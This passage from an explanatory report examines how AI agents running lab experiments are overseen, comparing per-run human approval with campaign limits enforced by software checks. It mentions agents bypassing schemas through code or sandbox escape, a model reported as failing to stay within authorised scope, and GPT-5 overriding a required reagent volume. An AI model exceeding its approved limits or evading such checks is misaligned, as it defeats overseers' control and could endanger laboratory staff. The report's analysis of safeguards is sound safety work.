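On the other hand, a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text, while a dangerous reaction may look like four ordinary numbers. The reviewer has to calculate the heat, and a tired person can skip that step without noticing. Bad proposals may also be much rarer than in Hossain and colleagues' study. Half of the requests there were unsafe, so the volunteers soon had a reason to be suspicious, whereas a chemist may approve 60 harmless runs without ever having one.

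It is therefore plausible that fatigue and automation bias affect people who approve experiments, but the software percentages are no guide to how much.

### Fewer requests, with more in each

Supporters of human review can accept all this and answer that the requests are badly designed. A laboratory could rank proposals by risk, send only the riskiest to a person, and show that person what has changed since the last run. In the same US consultation, Microsoft proposed sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers.

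Suppose the ranking sends one proposal in six to the reviewer, at unpredictable points. The reactor then hardly stops during working hours, and overnight it completes about five runs on average before a proposal needs review. That makes 12 or 13 runs a day, so the campaign takes about five working days instead of nine. The reviewer could spend half an hour on each of the ten proposals and still spend half as much time reading as before.

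It is less certain whether they would read more carefully. Yan tested a way to ask less often by having 35 participants first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but these participants blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those asked to approve every action. They also saved little time when the time spent setting rules was included. The estimated difference was 13 seconds and could easily have been zero.

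Lax rules were not the reason, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and people had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Participants who set rules accepted 66.8% of the unwanted actions they were prompted about, compared with 40.3% among those who saw every action. Perhaps having set the rules made them feel protected already. The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. The rules also sorted actions by kind, not risk, so the experiment doesn't show whether a good risk ranking would help. But it is evidence against the assumption that people automatically look harder at a shorter list.

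There is stronger evidence for showing more information in the approval request. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent later asks to send a file. The file name and recipient look fine, but the agent built the file from raw invoices several steps earlier. Run 42 of the heat-releasing campaign, which overfills the waste container, poses a similar problem. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the request, with 20 volunteers for each.

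| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, such as which file goes to whom | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

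Most of the improvement came from giving the volunteers more facts, first the exact action and then the restriction and the history. The one-sentence statement may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with and without the statement. For the chemist, the equivalent statement would be a line next to the approve button such as "this run brings the waste to 2.52 litres in a 2.5-litre container". Better requests also took about twice as long to judge as the plain description, which uses up some of the time saved by asking less often.

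A clearer display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. The final design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. This increase in confidence was large (0.85 standard deviations), but the sample of 12 people was very small.

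People who accepted wrong answers in these studies often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Attaching the agent's reasons to each request may therefore help reviewers find some errors but lead them to accept others. A chemist needs to see the calculation to discover that GPT-5.1 counted its platinum compound as pure platinum, but a fluent explanation may persuade them not to redo it. Similarly, Anthropic hides the agent's own commentary from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A laboratory could show the reviewer the settings and results before the agent's reasons, although none of these studies tested that order with people.

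Ranking adds a risk, because a dangerous proposal that gets a low rank never reaches the reviewer. An early version of Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. If a ranking of chemical proposals missed the same share, the reviewer would have to catch 1.2 times as large a share of the bad proposals they saw, for example 60% instead of 50%, to stop as many as a reviewer who sees everything.

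A laboratory can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by copying the design of Anthropic's experiment, in which nothing ran when a reviewer approved the dangerous command. Once a day, the approval page could show a proposal that would produce more heat than the reactor can remove, while software blocks it from reaching the pumps. Nine such proposals over nine working days would give only a rough estimate, but if the reviewer stops two of the nine, the laboratory is giving up a week of reactor time for very little protection.

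## Approving a campaign once and enforcing its limits in software

For the 60-run campaign, approving the limits once replaces ten hours of reviews with a single decision, so the chemist can spend an afternoon on it. That decision is harder than any one review because it covers runs that nobody has proposed yet. It protects people only if something stops the agent from running anything outside the limits.

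### What the approver accepts

A person who approves a campaign accepts every run its limits allow, including runs the optimizer will probably never choose. The chemist accepts all 10,000 combinations of settings, though at most 60 will be run. A chemist who considers a typical run, such as one at 50 °C and half a mole per litre, and judges it harmless has assessed only one of those combinations.

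Checking a sample of the combinations doesn't help much. If 1% of them are dangerous, an approver who examines 20 at random will find nothing wrong 82% of the time, because 0.99²⁰ is 0.82. Yet 60 runs drawn at random from the same combinations would include at least one dangerous run 45% of the time. An optimizer doesn't draw at random, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, depending on which combinations give good yields. Hot, concentrated mixtures usually react faster, so the search may well move towards the dangerous combinations.

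The approver therefore has to look for the worst run. If S is the search space and h(x) is the size of some hazard at settings x, every run is acceptable when

max h(x) over all x in S ≤ the most the laboratory can accept.

The maximum amount of starting material is easy to work out. The reactor holds 10 millilitres and the top concentration is 1.0 mole per litre, so no run can contain more than 10 millimoles. Heat requires a calculation or a test because it depends on several settings at once.

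Totals need the same treatment. The limits allow every run to be at 1.0 mole per litre, which would use up the starting material after run 30. The waste container is too small whatever the settings, and a reviewer can find this before the campaign starts by multiplying 60 runs by 60 millilitres to get 3.6 litres.

### What the limits have to fix

| Limit | Example for the heat-releasing reaction | What can go wrong without it |
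|---|---|---|
| Objective | The highest yield of one named product | The agent raises something easier, such as the amount of starting material consumed |
| Metric | The product signal divided by that of a reference compound, with a rule for invalid readings | A failed measurement counts as a bad result, or a lucky one as the best |
| Materials | The named starting material, reagent and solvent | The agent switches to a solvent whose hazards nobody has checked |
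| Ranges and combinations | The four ranges, plus a rule that excludes mixtures the reactor can't cool | Each setting is in range, but together they overheat the reactor |
| Method | The order and speed of addition, stirring, rinsing and analysis | The reagent goes in all at once, or results from different runs can't be compared |
| Quantities | 10 millilitres per run, and 300 millimoles and 2.5 litres of waste in total | A larger run holds more heat than the reactor can lose, or the waste overflows |
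| Number of runs | 60, including repeats and failures | The agent keeps using material after it has stopped learning |
| Expiry | Friday at 18:00 | The campaign resumes weeks later with old reagents and different people on duty |

Expiry is easy to forget, but without it an approval can stay open after a campaign stops. If the agent stops early, or a broken pump interrupts the campaign at run 35 of 60, the other 25 runs remain approved. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for an agent that runs computer experiments on aerospace control problems. The campaign has limits on time, number of experiments and cost, and it ends when it reaches any of them. The agent may ask to finish earlier but must justify the request. The system also rejects any configuration the agent has already tried, whereas a chemist who needs repeats would cap them instead.

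### Why the agent can't enforce its own limits

The simplest way to give an agent its limits is to write them in its prompt, but the agent must then apply them at every turn while also handling the goal, the results and its other instructions. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (2026), which concerns conversational agents, argues that a constraint in a prompt competes with all the other instructions there. A deterministic program can instead read the current state from an authoritative record and apply the constraint before the option reaches the model. In the Liverpool campaign, GPT-5.1 went back to an outdated platinum volume partly because its context window was limited, and it could lose track of a safety limit in the same way.

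An agent may also exceed a limit it remembers. OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within scope and authorization, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, propose dividing authority between the language model and a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a valid request must contain and the values each may take. The model keeps what they call conversational authority, so it interprets the goal, proposes actions and explains its choices. The schema has execution authority, the power to determine what actually runs. In a schema-gated system, software refuses any request that doesn't fit the schema, and the agent has no other way to act. Strickland and colleagues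 call a system schema-described if it has a schema but the agent can bypass it.

A laboratory can mistake a range check on the request form for a limit on what the agent can do. Many agents can write and run Python. If that Python can reach the pump controller over the laboratory network, the agent can start the pumps without filling in a request, and even a perfect range check on the form won't stop it.

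Strickland and colleagues also want the gate to check whole workflows. In their example, one step of a computation loads a dataset and the next trains a model on specified columns. Each request can be valid by itself even if the dataset doesn't contain those columns. A chemical equivalent would be a rinse scheduled before the analysis, where both steps are legitimate but the product is discarded before it can be analyzed.

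The totals of a campaign call for one more extension, since the check has to know what earlier runs used. For the heat-releasing reaction, software could accept settings x as run n only if all of these hold:

- x is in the approved search space S, including its rules on combinations
- starting material used so far + the amount in x ≤ 300 millimoles
- waste in the container + waste from x ≤ 2.5 litres
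- n ≤ 60, and the approval has not expired.

The third line reliably stops run 42, which would overfill the waste container, at any time of day or night. But the check needs the container's actual level, so if a technician empties the container without recording it, the check will stop a harmless run.

The case for schema gating is mostly an argument so far, because Strickland and colleagues have not yet tested their architecture in use. They interviewed 18 industrial experts and had language models score 20 software systems for how strictly they control execution and how freely users can talk to them. Only two systems did well on both. Most of the researchers work for Intellegens, a company that sells software to the kind of organisation they interviewed. They acknowledge that a gated system can only do what somebody has written a schema for, and that schemas are most likely to be missing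 in new research. A schema also can't establish that an experiment is scientifically appropriate.

### The Toronto measurement campaign

Liu and colleagues in Toronto built a system that applied limits of this kind to a real instrument. Their campaign studied a reaction that uses an oxidant, a reagent that removes electrons, to join two molecules of p-toluidine into a dye. The agent proposed a screen of six oxidant systems at four loadings each, plus four controls, and chemists reviewed it. People then pipetted the 28 mixtures into a plate by hand, let them react for 16 hours, stopped the reactions and filtered the samples. The plate then went into a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates the components of a sample and measures their masses. The agent chose which well to inject next, interpreted the data and ranked the oxidants.

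Before the campaign, the agent drafted the limits from the researcher's request, and an approval card appeared in their shared chat. The card listed the wells the agent could use, the objective, the maximum number of injections and the measurement method, with buttons to approve or deny. The campaign couldn't submit anything until the researcher approved the card, and after that no injection needed further approval.

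Because the agent had written the objective in its own words, the researcher had to check that it still matched the original request. With a single approval, the researcher gets no later approval request that might reveal a mistake. The limits that Liu and colleagues list also don't include an expiry. The agent rereads the saved state at every turn so that a campaign can survive a software restart. That is useful after a crash, but it could also let an unfinished campaign continue long after its approver has stopped thinking about it.

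A separate switch turned agent execution on and off, so a researcher could withdraw permission for an evening without rewriting the approved limits. When it was on, the agent could also submit single injections outside any campaign. Of the agent's 31 injections, 11 took place this way before the researcher approved the campaign, and they did not count towards its limit. This hardly matters for tiny samples, but a limit on a toxic reagent would have to count every use by the agent, inside or outside a campaign.

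Each request then had to pass a chain of checks:

1. Software in the agent's process checked the emergency stop, the execution switch, the approved limits and the method's settings.
2. The laboratory's record service checked that the sample existed and belonged to a project the researcher could use, and opened a record for the measurement.
3. A program on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument and checked the list of approved methods, the length of the queue and the state of the machine.
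4. After submission, software immediately polled the instrument to see whether the run had failed to start.

The language model carried out none of these checks. But the check on wells and number of injections ran on the same server as the agent, and the instrument's computer independently enforced only the approved methods and the traffic rules. If an agent escaped its Python sandbox and changed the first check, the later ones might not detect an extra injection. A cautious laboratory would also enforce the most important limits on the computer that controls the equipment.

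The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason for the refusal | Requests | What it prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not enabled agent execution | 1 | An injection without permission |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two submissions competing for the machine |
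| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | A runaway loop |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending two injections on one well |
| The queue was full | 1 | More than 20 waiting runs |

Most of the 465 calls only read or analysed data, so refusals made up a much larger share of the agent's attempts to use the instrument than of all calls. After the first refusal in the table, the agent posted its request in the chat and waited for the researcher to enable execution.

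Nine of the 12 refusals were about traffic. None of the 12 stopped a request for an unapproved well, a different method or an injection beyond the limit. The campaign therefore shows that the software could coordinate an agent with a busy instrument, and that this agent did not try to exceed its approved limits. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the agent had tried. A laboratory could test this in a few minutes by disconnecting the instrument and sending forbidden requests itself, such as a request for an unapproved well or for one injection too many.

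The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The checks made all 12 of their refusals in the first 52 minutes of the record, and none while the researcher was silent. Under per-experiment approval, someone would have had to answer 13 requests in those hours, or the instrument would have waited.

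The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two as probable sample transfer failures, and organic chemists confirmed this. It ranked potassium permanganate far above the other oxidants, as did a separate analysis in the manufacturer's software. The hypochlorite mixtures used up nearly all the starting material but made far less dye than permanganate did. If the approved metric had been starting material consumed, the agent could have followed its limits exactly and still recommended the wrong oxidant.

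### How the approved number of runs changed the search

The physical campaign can't show how well the agent chooses under a tight limit, because partway through the researcher asked for every well to be covered and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the data in 23 simulated campaigns with limits from 1 to 28 injections. A simulated instrument gave the same agent, Claude Opus 5, the stored result for a well only after the agent had selected it. A campaign counted as a success if the agent identified the best well, which held four equivalents of permanganate.

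| Injections allowed | Campaigns | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance of measuring it with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Random choices would have succeeded in all 14 campaigns with eight or more injections only about once in 6,500 attempts, so the agent clearly did better than chance, but chance is a weak baseline. On this plate, measuring the highest loading of each oxidant, row by row, would have reached the best well at the fifth injection, while the agent typically reached it at about the seventh. This simple schedule looks good partly in hindsight, but a chemist in a hurry might also try it, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with any such rule.

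The campaign with 28 injections is the most interesting one for an approver. Although its prompt had told it to minimize injections, the agent had enough to measure every well, and it worked through the plate in order and did not reach the best condition until injection 21. When injections were scarce, it went first to the wells it expected to be informative.

This replay suggests that the agent may treat the limit as part of the task. An approver may therefore be wrong to see a generous limit as harmless on the grounds that the agent can always stop early. There was only one campaign at 28 injections, so the result could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues sensibly conclude from it that a person should set the number deliberately, and that the objective should state whether the aim is to find the best condition quickly or to map the whole plate. With 12 or more injections, every replay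 recovered the full ranking of the six oxidant systems, so a limit of eight would have been too low for a researcher who wanted that ranking.

### What the Toronto campaign did not test

The agent chose measurements for samples whose reactions had finished before its first injection, so a bad choice could waste instrument time or a fraction of a microlitre of liquid. An agent that chooses the next reaction can cause a different kind of harm, and the Toronto safeguards have not yet been tested on that task.

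None of the checks assessed chemical hazard. If the method and instrument were in order, they would have accepted any registered well on the approved list, whatever it contained. The campaign relied on the review people had done of the chemistry when they designed the plate. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a chemical safety agent to assess the hazards before a person approves the limits.

Nobody used the stop controls during the campaign either. One button cancels the agent's current turn. The emergency stop blocks new submissions and freezes the campaign until a person releases it. Neither interrupts an injection the instrument has already started, which is acceptable for a seven-minute measurement. For a reaction that continues after the pumps stop, the approver would want someone to test the stop with harmless liquids first.

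### Protein synthesis in a cloud laboratory

A much larger assay campaign did let a model choose what to mix. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 to look for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that users control remotely through software, mixed and measured the recipes. Each reaction was 20 microlitres, and each 384-well plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes.

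In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates that GPT-5 designed, with 29,527 different recipes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts the project's total higher, at 580 plates and more than 36,000 recipes. The best recipe made a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published one.

| Round | Plates | What people changed for this round |
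|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | Several stock solutions, after GPT-5 noted that copies of the same recipe gave very different results |
| 1 | 32 | GPT-5 now had the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | New reagents, some of which GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | A new DNA template and better cell extract; internet access, analysis tools, more laboratory data and the best published recipe for GPT-5 |
| 4 | 62 | Little, since the approach stayed similar |
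| 5 | 128 | A new scoring rubric for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

The division of work resembles campaign-level approval, although Smith and colleagues don't describe a formal sign-off. People chose the objective, the reagents, the stock solutions and the total volume. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, and people prepared and loaded the materials. GPT-5 chose the recipes. Before the laboratory ran a plate, a schema checked its layout, the standards and controls, the number of replicates, and whether each reagent was available and its volume permitted. Not every design passed, so the team asked for twice as many as it needed. It chose among the valid ones using another language model's critique in the first three rounds, random selection in the next two, and the rubric in the last.

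Approving each recipe separately was unrealistic, because reading all 29,527 at ten minutes each would have taken one person more than two years of full-time work. Reviewing whole plates would have been possible, since 480 ten-minute reviews would have taken 80 hours over six months.

Two flawed plates show what those 80 hours might have achieved. Every reaction needed 2 microlitres of a base buffer. In one design, GPT-5 tried to override that amount to make room for other reagents, and the reactions ended up larger than 20 microlitres. The team added a rule to the schema to prevent this from happening again. In a later design, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Of the reagents it was supposed to choose, every well received only glucose and ribose, and the plate made no protein. A biologist would probably have spotted the problem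 in seconds, but the design passed the schema's checks because both reagents and their volumes were permitted.

*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) found the same gap in office-type tasks. Across six Python set-ups, fitting the schema was separate from being correct, and the two differed most when models extracted information or checked compliance. The number of proposals that pass a laboratory's checks therefore doesn't show how many are sensible.

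Two bad plates in 480 is a rate of 0.4%, counting only the fundamental flaws that the researchers discovered afterwards. If plate reviews had caught both, they would have taken 40 hours of reading for each bad plate, and that time was probably worth more than the plate. The schema was good enough for this campaign because a mistake wasted only a plate of tiny reactions, and the team could then write the missing rule and carry on. With the heat-releasing reaction, the mistake that reveals a missing rule could injure someone, so the chemist has to get the rule on combinations right before the first run.

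## Why safe ranges for single parameters can allow unsafe combinations

How hard it is to write the chemist's rule on combinations depends on what kind of search space the campaign has.

### Lists, ranges and open shelves

The simplest search space is a finite list, such as the 28 wells in Toronto. An approver can read every entry, so one approval can mean that a person has judged every possible run, but reading takes longer as the list grows. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) reviews a project that searched for light-driven catalysts in two stages. In the first, an optimizer guided the choice of 55 molecules, from a list of 560, to make and test. In the second, the project tested 107 of 4,500 possible formulations and raised the best yield from 71% to 88%, while random sampling reached 75%.

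Reviewing 4,500 formulations at one minute each would take 75 hours. But software can calculate the heat of every entry on a finite list and sort them, so a reviewer can start with the 50 with the highest values. The 560 molecules are harder to judge this way, because there may be no hazard data for a molecule that nobody has made.

A list also becomes too long to read if the order of steps matters. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a machine has four choices at each injection, so five injections allow 1,024 sequences and 32 allow about 2 × 10¹⁹.

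The chemist's own campaign has ranges for four parameters. Nobody can review every combination the ranges allow, because there is always another setting between any two. A single approval for the whole campaign therefore depends on calculating the worst run that the ranges allow.

In an open space, the agent may also add reagents, and it can have a good reason to do so. In one campaign run by Möller and colleagues, the agent mixed liquids to reach a target contact angle, the angle at which a drop meets a surface. It lowered the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°, just short of the target of 65° ± 1°. It then concluded that the available reagents probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing the formulation. Because it only recommended the change, a person could still consider the new ingredient. An agent with permission to fetch the ingredient itself would have gone beyond what the approver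 had reviewed.

The number of combinations grows faster than the number of reagents. The 25 ingredients of the Liverpool campaign form 300 pairs, and a 26th would add 25 more. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that stores chemical compatibility in a matrix and rejects hazardous combinations in simulation before any experiment runs. Such a matrix needs a rule for empty cells, because an empty cell may mean that two reagents are compatible or that nobody has checked. It also covers only pairs unless someone adds larger combinations, so it can miss cases where a third ingredient speeds up a reaction between two others that would barely react without it.

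A single approval of an open space can therefore cover only the procedure for admitting new reagents. A sensible procedure would let the agent use any reagent whose pairs are all filled in and send every other request to a person.

### The heat calculation

To find the worst run in a set of ranges, the chemist can assume that the cooling fails when all the starting material is in the reactor and none of it has reacted. All the heat of the reaction then warms the mixture. The increase is called the adiabatic temperature rise, where adiabatic means that no heat escapes:

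ΔT = Q · c / C,

where Q is the heat released per mole, c is the concentration and C is the heat needed to warm one litre of the mixture by one degree. As an illustration, take Q = 150 kilojoules per mole and C = 1.7 kilojoules per litre per degree. Each mole per litre then adds 150 / 1.7, or about 88 degrees. Suppose too that the mixture starts to decompose at 160 °C.

The temperature rise from a concentrated mixture adds to the reactor's starting temperature. The ranges in the chemist's campaign go up to 80 °C and 1.0 mole per litre, and at both upper limits the reactor reaches 80 + 88 = 168 °C. The approved space therefore already contains a dangerous region, which is easy to miss because it makes up only about 0.7% of the possible combinations of temperature and concentration.

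Suppose the yield is still improving at 1.0 mole per litre, and the chemist wants to raise the upper limit to 1.5. The chemist usually works at 25 °C and 0.5 moles per litre, and checks the new limits by changing one setting at a time.

| Starting temperature | Concentration (moles per litre) | Temperature if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 0.5 | 69 °C |
| 80 °C | 0.5 | 124 °C |
| 25 °C | 1.5 | 157 °C |
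| 80 °C | 1.5 | 212 °C |

The second and third rows are both below 160 °C, so each range passes its own check, but the fourth row is 52 degrees above that limit. In the widened space, about 18% of the combinations exceed the limit, so 60 runs drawn at random would include about 11 of them. The other two parameters don't help, because one equivalent of reagent is already enough to use up all the starting material, and the reaction time makes no difference if the cooling fails at the start.

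The calculation overstates the danger for a small reactor. Ten millilitres at 1.5 moles per litre release 2.25 kilojoules, about half a dietary calorie, and a vessel that small loses heat quickly even without cooling. The solvent might also boil before 160 °C, which would absorb heat but raise the pressure. In other ways the calculation understates the danger, because it stops at the temperature where decomposition begins. *Runaway reactions and vapor cloud explosions* (Copelli, Torretta and colleagues, 2014) explains that the unwanted reactions are usually much faster and release more heat than the intended one. Gas from the decomposition can also pressurise the reactor.

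### The Synthron explosion

A combination of modest changes destroyed a chemical plant in Morganton, North Carolina, on 31 January 2006. Synthron made paint additives there by linking small molecules called monomers into polymers, a reaction that gives off heat. The heat boiled the solvent, and a water-cooled condenser turned the vapour back into liquid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007) reconstructs what happened when a customer ordered 12% more than a standard batch.

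The plant superintendent scaled up the recipe to avoid running two half-size batches. The plant was also short of one of its two solvents, so the managers made up half the shortfall with the other, which boils at a higher temperature.

| Change to the recipe | Size |
|---|---|
| Total monomer | 12% more |
| Lower-boiling solvent | 12% less |
| Higher-boiling solvent | 6% more |

A rule that allowed every quantity to vary by 15% would have accepted all three changes. But the recipe added the monomer in two stages, and the superintendent put almost all the extra into the first. The reactor therefore started with 45% more monomer than usual, which implies that the first stage normally received only about a quarter of the total. The monomer concentration rose by 27% and the mixture's boiling point by almost 5 °C. Together, the changes raised the peak heat output to at least 2.3 times that of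 the standard recipe, more than the condenser could remove. Solvent vapour escaped and exploded, killing one worker and injuring 14.

The managers did ask for a review. The plant's chemist, who had been there for three weeks, looked at the change in solvents and estimated that it would raise the boiling point by about 1 °C. Neither the chemist nor the managers considered how the larger amount and concentration of monomer would affect the heat output, so the review missed the danger created by the recipe as a whole.

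A joint calculation could have stopped this batch, but so could a 15% limit on the monomer in the reactor at the start, instead of on the total. That limit would have caught the 45% increase, so the approver's choice of which quantities to limit also matters. Synthron had no record of the condenser's cooling capacity and no automatic emergency cooling. The condenser was fouled, and the workers had fastened the reactor's hatch with only four of its 18 clamps. The case shows that limits on single quantities can fail in a real reaction, even when they seem to be based on experience. It doesn't show how often an agent would find an unsafe combination, because people ran this 1,500-gallon industrial reactor without an optimizer.

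### A rule that joins the parameters

The repair for the chemist's campaign is a joint constraint, a rule that limits several parameters together:

T + 88 · c ≤ 160,

where T is the starting temperature in °C and c is the concentration in moles per litre. At 80 °C, the rule allows up to 0.91 moles per litre. At 50 °C it allows 1.25, and at 28 °C or below it allows the full 1.5. In the pharmaceutical industry, an approved "design space" can include rules of this kind.

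The chemist could instead keep separate ranges and shrink them until every combination they allow is safe. The largest safe choice keeps the full temperature range and caps the concentration at 0.9 moles per litre. That leaves 57% of the widened space, compared with 82% under the joint rule, so it excludes about 30% of the safe combinations, including all the cool, concentrated mixtures, which may be among the best. Separate ranges are still easier to read, explain and check, so a laboratory that doesn't need those mixtures might reasonably prefer them.

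The rule also needs a safety margin, because an optimizer may settle on the boundary if the yield keeps improving up to it. At 80 °C and 0.90 moles per litre, the worst case is 159 °C. If the pump delivers 5% too much starting material, the worst case rises to 163 °C. Such an error is plausible, since 28% of the powder doses in Liverpool were wrong by at least one step.

An error in the heat of reaction matters more. If the true figure were 200 kilojoules per mole, the same run would reach 186 °C, even though software had certified it as safe. The chemist therefore has to measure the heat of reaction before relying on the rule, and might replace 160 with 140 to leave room for smaller errors. The lower number would rule out about a third of the widened space.

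### How the space changes with more parameters

With two parameters, the chemist can draw the search space as a rectangle and see the dangerous corner. With d parameters, the space has 2ᵈ corners, and a larger share of it lies near some limit as d grows. If "near" means within 10% of the range from either end, only the middle 80% of each parameter's range is away from its limits, so the share of the space near at least one limit is 1 − 0.8ᵈ. This is more than half the space when there are four or more parameters.

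| Parameters | Share of the space near a limit | Corners | Pairs of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 59% | 16 | 6 |
| 7 | 79% | 128 | 21 |
| 25 | 99.6% | about 34 million | 300 |

A chemist who judges a campaign by a typical run in the middle of every range is therefore considering only a small part of a seven-parameter space. This doesn't mean most other runs are dangerous. A random run has a 1% chance of having two particular parameters both in the top 10% of their ranges, however many other parameters there are.

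The approver does not always have to examine every combination of extreme values. Heat rises with both temperature and concentration, so the worst case has both at their maximum, and one calculation covers the whole space. This works for any hazard that only gets worse as each parameter moves in a known direction, but not for hazards that peak in the middle of a range. A flammable vapour, for example, burns only when its share of the air is neither too low nor too high. An approver who checked only the lowest and highest concentrations could find both safe and miss the danger between them.

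### Whether optimizers favour the edges

A dangerous corner of the parameter space matters more if the optimizer is likely to visit it, and there are good mathematical reasons to expect that some optimizers will. Bayesian optimization gives extra weight to points where its model is uncertain, and the model is most uncertain far from earlier runs. If the first run is in the centre and all d parameters have ranges of the same width, a corner is √d times as far from that run as the nearest edge, or twice as far with four parameters.

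*Correcting boundary over-exploration deficiencies in Bayesian optimization with virtual derivative sign observations* (2017) treats over-exploring the edges of the search space as a flaw of most selection rules, because it wastes runs. *New Heuristics for Parallel and Scalable Bayesian Optimization* (2018) says that a few runs are enough to explore the edges with one or two parameters, but that many are needed with more. Its solution is to reject points on the edges.

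*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves a stronger result for linear models. Such a model predicts that yield keeps rising in some direction, and its uncertainty grows in that direction too. Expected improvement increases with both, so the highest score is always on the boundary. The proof doesn't cover the more flexible models that many laboratories use. For a more common case, *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?* (2026) finds that rules driven by uncertainty can select points at corners and on faces before they reach the interior. Random starting points reduce the problem, as does Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible version of the results from the model and tests its peak, usually in the interior.

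This literature is about wasted runs, and its remedies don't make a campaign safe. If the chemist starts with 12 random runs in the widened space, there is a 91% chance that at least one exceeds 160 °C in the worst case. Rejecting points on the edges would still allow a run at 75 °C and 1.4 moles per litre, which reaches almost 200 °C.

There is less evidence about language models. Opus 5 tried all four corners early in each of its dye campaigns, but GPT-5.1 kept to a narrow group of formulations in Liverpool. A model that repeats familiar recipes may avoid the edges, but this is not a reliable safeguard. Sometimes the best result is at the edge, as it was in Toronto, where the winning well had the highest permanganate loading on the plate. An optimizer that works well would then concentrate its experiments there.

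### Giving the optimizer the rule

If the chemist knows the rule beforehand, the optimizer can use it directly. In Bayesian optimization with known constraints, the program calculates expected improvement as usual but chooses the highest-scoring setting only from those that satisfy the rule. Möller and colleagues note that general-purpose packages such as BoTorch and Ax already support constraints, so the chemist doesn't need to develop a new method.

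A software check outside the optimizer is still necessary, for the reasons in the previous section, but it works badly unless the optimizer also includes the rule. Suppose the optimizer proposes 80 °C and 1.5 moles per litre, and the check blocks the run. With no new yield data, that point still has the highest score, so the optimizer proposes it again. Some programmers might get around this by recording a yield of zero for each blocked run. The model would then predict low yields for hot, concentrated mixtures and lower its predictions for safe mixtures just inside the boundary. It is better to put the same rule in both programs, so that the optimizer makes useful proposals and the check enforces the rule.

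The check also has to test whether the combination is safe. RoboChem-Flex compares each proposal with what the platform can currently deliver. This check would allow the dangerous run at 80 °C and 1.5 moles per litre if the reactor could hold that temperature and pump a solution of that concentration.

### Learning the limit during the campaign

When nobody knows the rule in advance, safe Bayesian optimization tries to learn it while avoiding unsafe runs. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced the best-known version, SafeOpt, in 2015. It starts from settings known to be safe and expands only as far as the results justify.

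For example, suppose the pressure in the reactor must stay below 4 bar, and the chemist is confident that it never rises by more than 6 bar for each extra mole per litre. After a run at 0.5 moles per litre, the model puts the pressure there at no more than 2.2 bar. There are 1.8 bar to spare, so the next run can go up by 1.8 / 6 = 0.3, to 0.8 moles per litre. If the upper estimate at 0.8 is 2.8 bar, the limit moves to 1.0. In general, a new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x, already accepted as safe, satisfies

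u(x) + L · d(x, x′) ≤ h,

where u(x) is the upper estimate of the hazard at x, L is the steepest possible slope, d is the distance between the two settings and h is the limit. Within the safe region, SafeOpt divides its runs between those that might give the best result and those that might enlarge the region.

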